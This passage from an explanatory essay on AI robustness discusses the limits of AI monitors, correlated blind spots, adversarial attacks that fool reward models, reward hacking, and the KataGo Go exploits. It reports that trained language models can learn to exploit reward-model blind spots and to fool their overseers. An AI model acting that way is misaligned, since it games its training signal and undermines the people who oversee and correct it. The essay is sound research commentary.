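| Scoring the main system's behaviour during training | medium | high | high |
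| Providing examples to imitate | medium | low | low to medium |
| Answering parts of a question for copies of itself | high | low | medium |
| Testing or inspecting the finished system | low | medium | low to medium |

A monitor that only checks the finished system is safer than one used to train it, because the system gets no reward for fooling the monitor. But a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive system because it failed one check. The developers will probably adjust the training and test it again, and each attempt is another chance to produce a system that passes because the monitor missed the problem.

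Using several monitors helps less if they share a blind spot. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous outputs. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25%, but if they make the same errors, both will miss the same 5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether AI safety methods used in layers would fail independently or together. The Go results give some reason for concern, since KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudged rings of stones although different teams had trained them.

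### Attacks on reward models

The first part of this argument, that strong reward models have blind spots an optimizer can find, now has direct support. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model would score highly but a second would score poorly. The attacker succeeded over 80% of the time against each of three leading reward models. It had 8 billion parameters, while the largest reward model it attacked had 340 billion. Some of the successful answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

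As in Go, a small system had found absurd-looking inputs that a much larger one misjudged. A later study, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), also found that greater size did not protect reward models. It tested related models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none known to have had adversarial training. One type of attack worked better as the models got larger, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

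It is less clear how often ordinary training would find these blind spots. Bukharin and colleagues compared their attacker with a language model trained against the reward model for three times as long as was useful. On 128 test questions, with another reward model used in place of human judgement, the attacker succeeded every time and the overtrained model only 7.6% of the time. An optimizer trained to find mistakes evidently finds many more than one trained only to score well.

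But ordinary training does find some of the blind spots that an attacker can exploit. When Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on the attacker's answers, language models could train against those reward models for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. Similar blind spots must therefore have contributed to reward hacking in ordinary training.

The repair also worked better than any in Go. Bukharin and colleagues added about a thousand pairs of answers per round, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked, even when they trained a new attacker. KataGo still lost to new attackers after nine rounds.

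The comparison may make the reward models look better than they are, however, because this attack can find only mistakes on which two reward models disagree. If both overrate an answer, the attacker gets little reward. If researchers had searched for KataGo's weaknesses in positions where it disagreed with Leela Zero, they might have missed many rings for the same reason.

### Whether human feedback can keep up

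A commenter on Gleave and McLean's post argued that training on human feedback doesn't require a robust reward model, because the reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current language model gives. If people keep judging its latest answers, they will see the bad ones that the reward model overrates, and their judgements will correct the reward model. Poor robustness would then mean that developers need more human judgements, though the commenter expected larger models to need fewer.

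A defender of the post replied that the difference could be enormous. The number of corrections needed might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model generalizes well from each one, but exponentially if it has to see most kinds of mistake separately. Rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might also train the language model to get better at fooling its overseers, and later corrections might not fully undo this.

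Both sides have some evidence. KataGo needed new examples for each new kind of ring, which fits the pessimistic view of how corrections generalize. Two rounds were enough for Bukharin and colleagues' reward models, which fits the optimistic view, at least for one method of attack. The commenter's argument also assumes that people can recognize a bad answer. Gleave and McLean doubt that this will remain true as AI systems take on tasks that people can't easily judge, and developers want AI helpers partly to assist with those tasks.

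The defender also suggested a way to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. Developers could train a language model against the current reward model, have people judge the results, and then discard that language model. They would correct the reward model and train again from the earlier version of the language model. This would need many more human judgements than the usual method, and the number of extra judgements would measure how much more work the lack of robustness creates.

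### The optimistic reading of Go

The Go results also support a more reassuring view for people who worry mainly about powerful systems pursuing harmful goals. KataGo's designers optimized it very strongly for an exact objective, and it became superb at Go. When the attacks worked, it lost games through blunders, not through skilful pursuit of a different goal. On this view, Go is a success for strong optimization, with some gaps in skill that only a specialist opponent exposed.

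The attacker had unusual advantages. In the forum discussion *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a commenter stressed that the attack depended heavily on training against an accurate copy of the program, with access to its likely moves, and on facing a series of stronger versions. Most systems will never meet an attacker with so many attempts. KataGo still plays as well against ordinary users as it did before anyone found its weakness involving ring-shaped groups.

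Many mistakes are also harmless even when an attacker can cause them. Gleave and McLean give the example of a self-driving car whose reward model assigns +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing, and, by mistake, +3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but the car would still avoid crashing. A system that avoids disasters may be safe enough even if people can still trick it in small ways.

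Gleave and McLean accept much of this. They agree that most adversarial failures look like incompetence, and they don't expect an AI system to cause a catastrophe just because someone has exploited it. They even count the failures as some evidence that very powerful AI is further away, though by 2023 they thought most people had already taken this into account.

Critics of the optimistic reading reply that a flawed model, when used to train another, can produce a competent system with the wrong aim. A reward model that overrates a certain kind of bad answer has only made a mistake, as KataGo does when it misjudges its ring of stones. But a language model trained against that reward model may become very good at giving that kind of answer. KataGo avoided this problem because its training was always tied to the actual results of games. Most useful tasks have no such exact score, so the optimistic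 reading applies least where developers have to rely on a trained model to judge the output.

The attacker's advantages are also less unusual in that setting. During training, a language model makes a huge number of attempts against a reward model that stays fixed between updates. An outside attacker may not need unrestricted access to the system either, since Pelrine beat Leela Zero with a method learned from games against KataGo.

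How serious this is depends partly on whether helpers become robust before developers need to rely on them for very powerful systems. In March 2023, Gleave and McLean gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. By "solve" they meant that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so smaller failures could remain. They cited cryptography as a hopeful precedent, since code-breakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries, but the standard adopted in 2001 has withstood attack ever since. But they were more hopeful about training methods that would still work if the helpers had blind spots.
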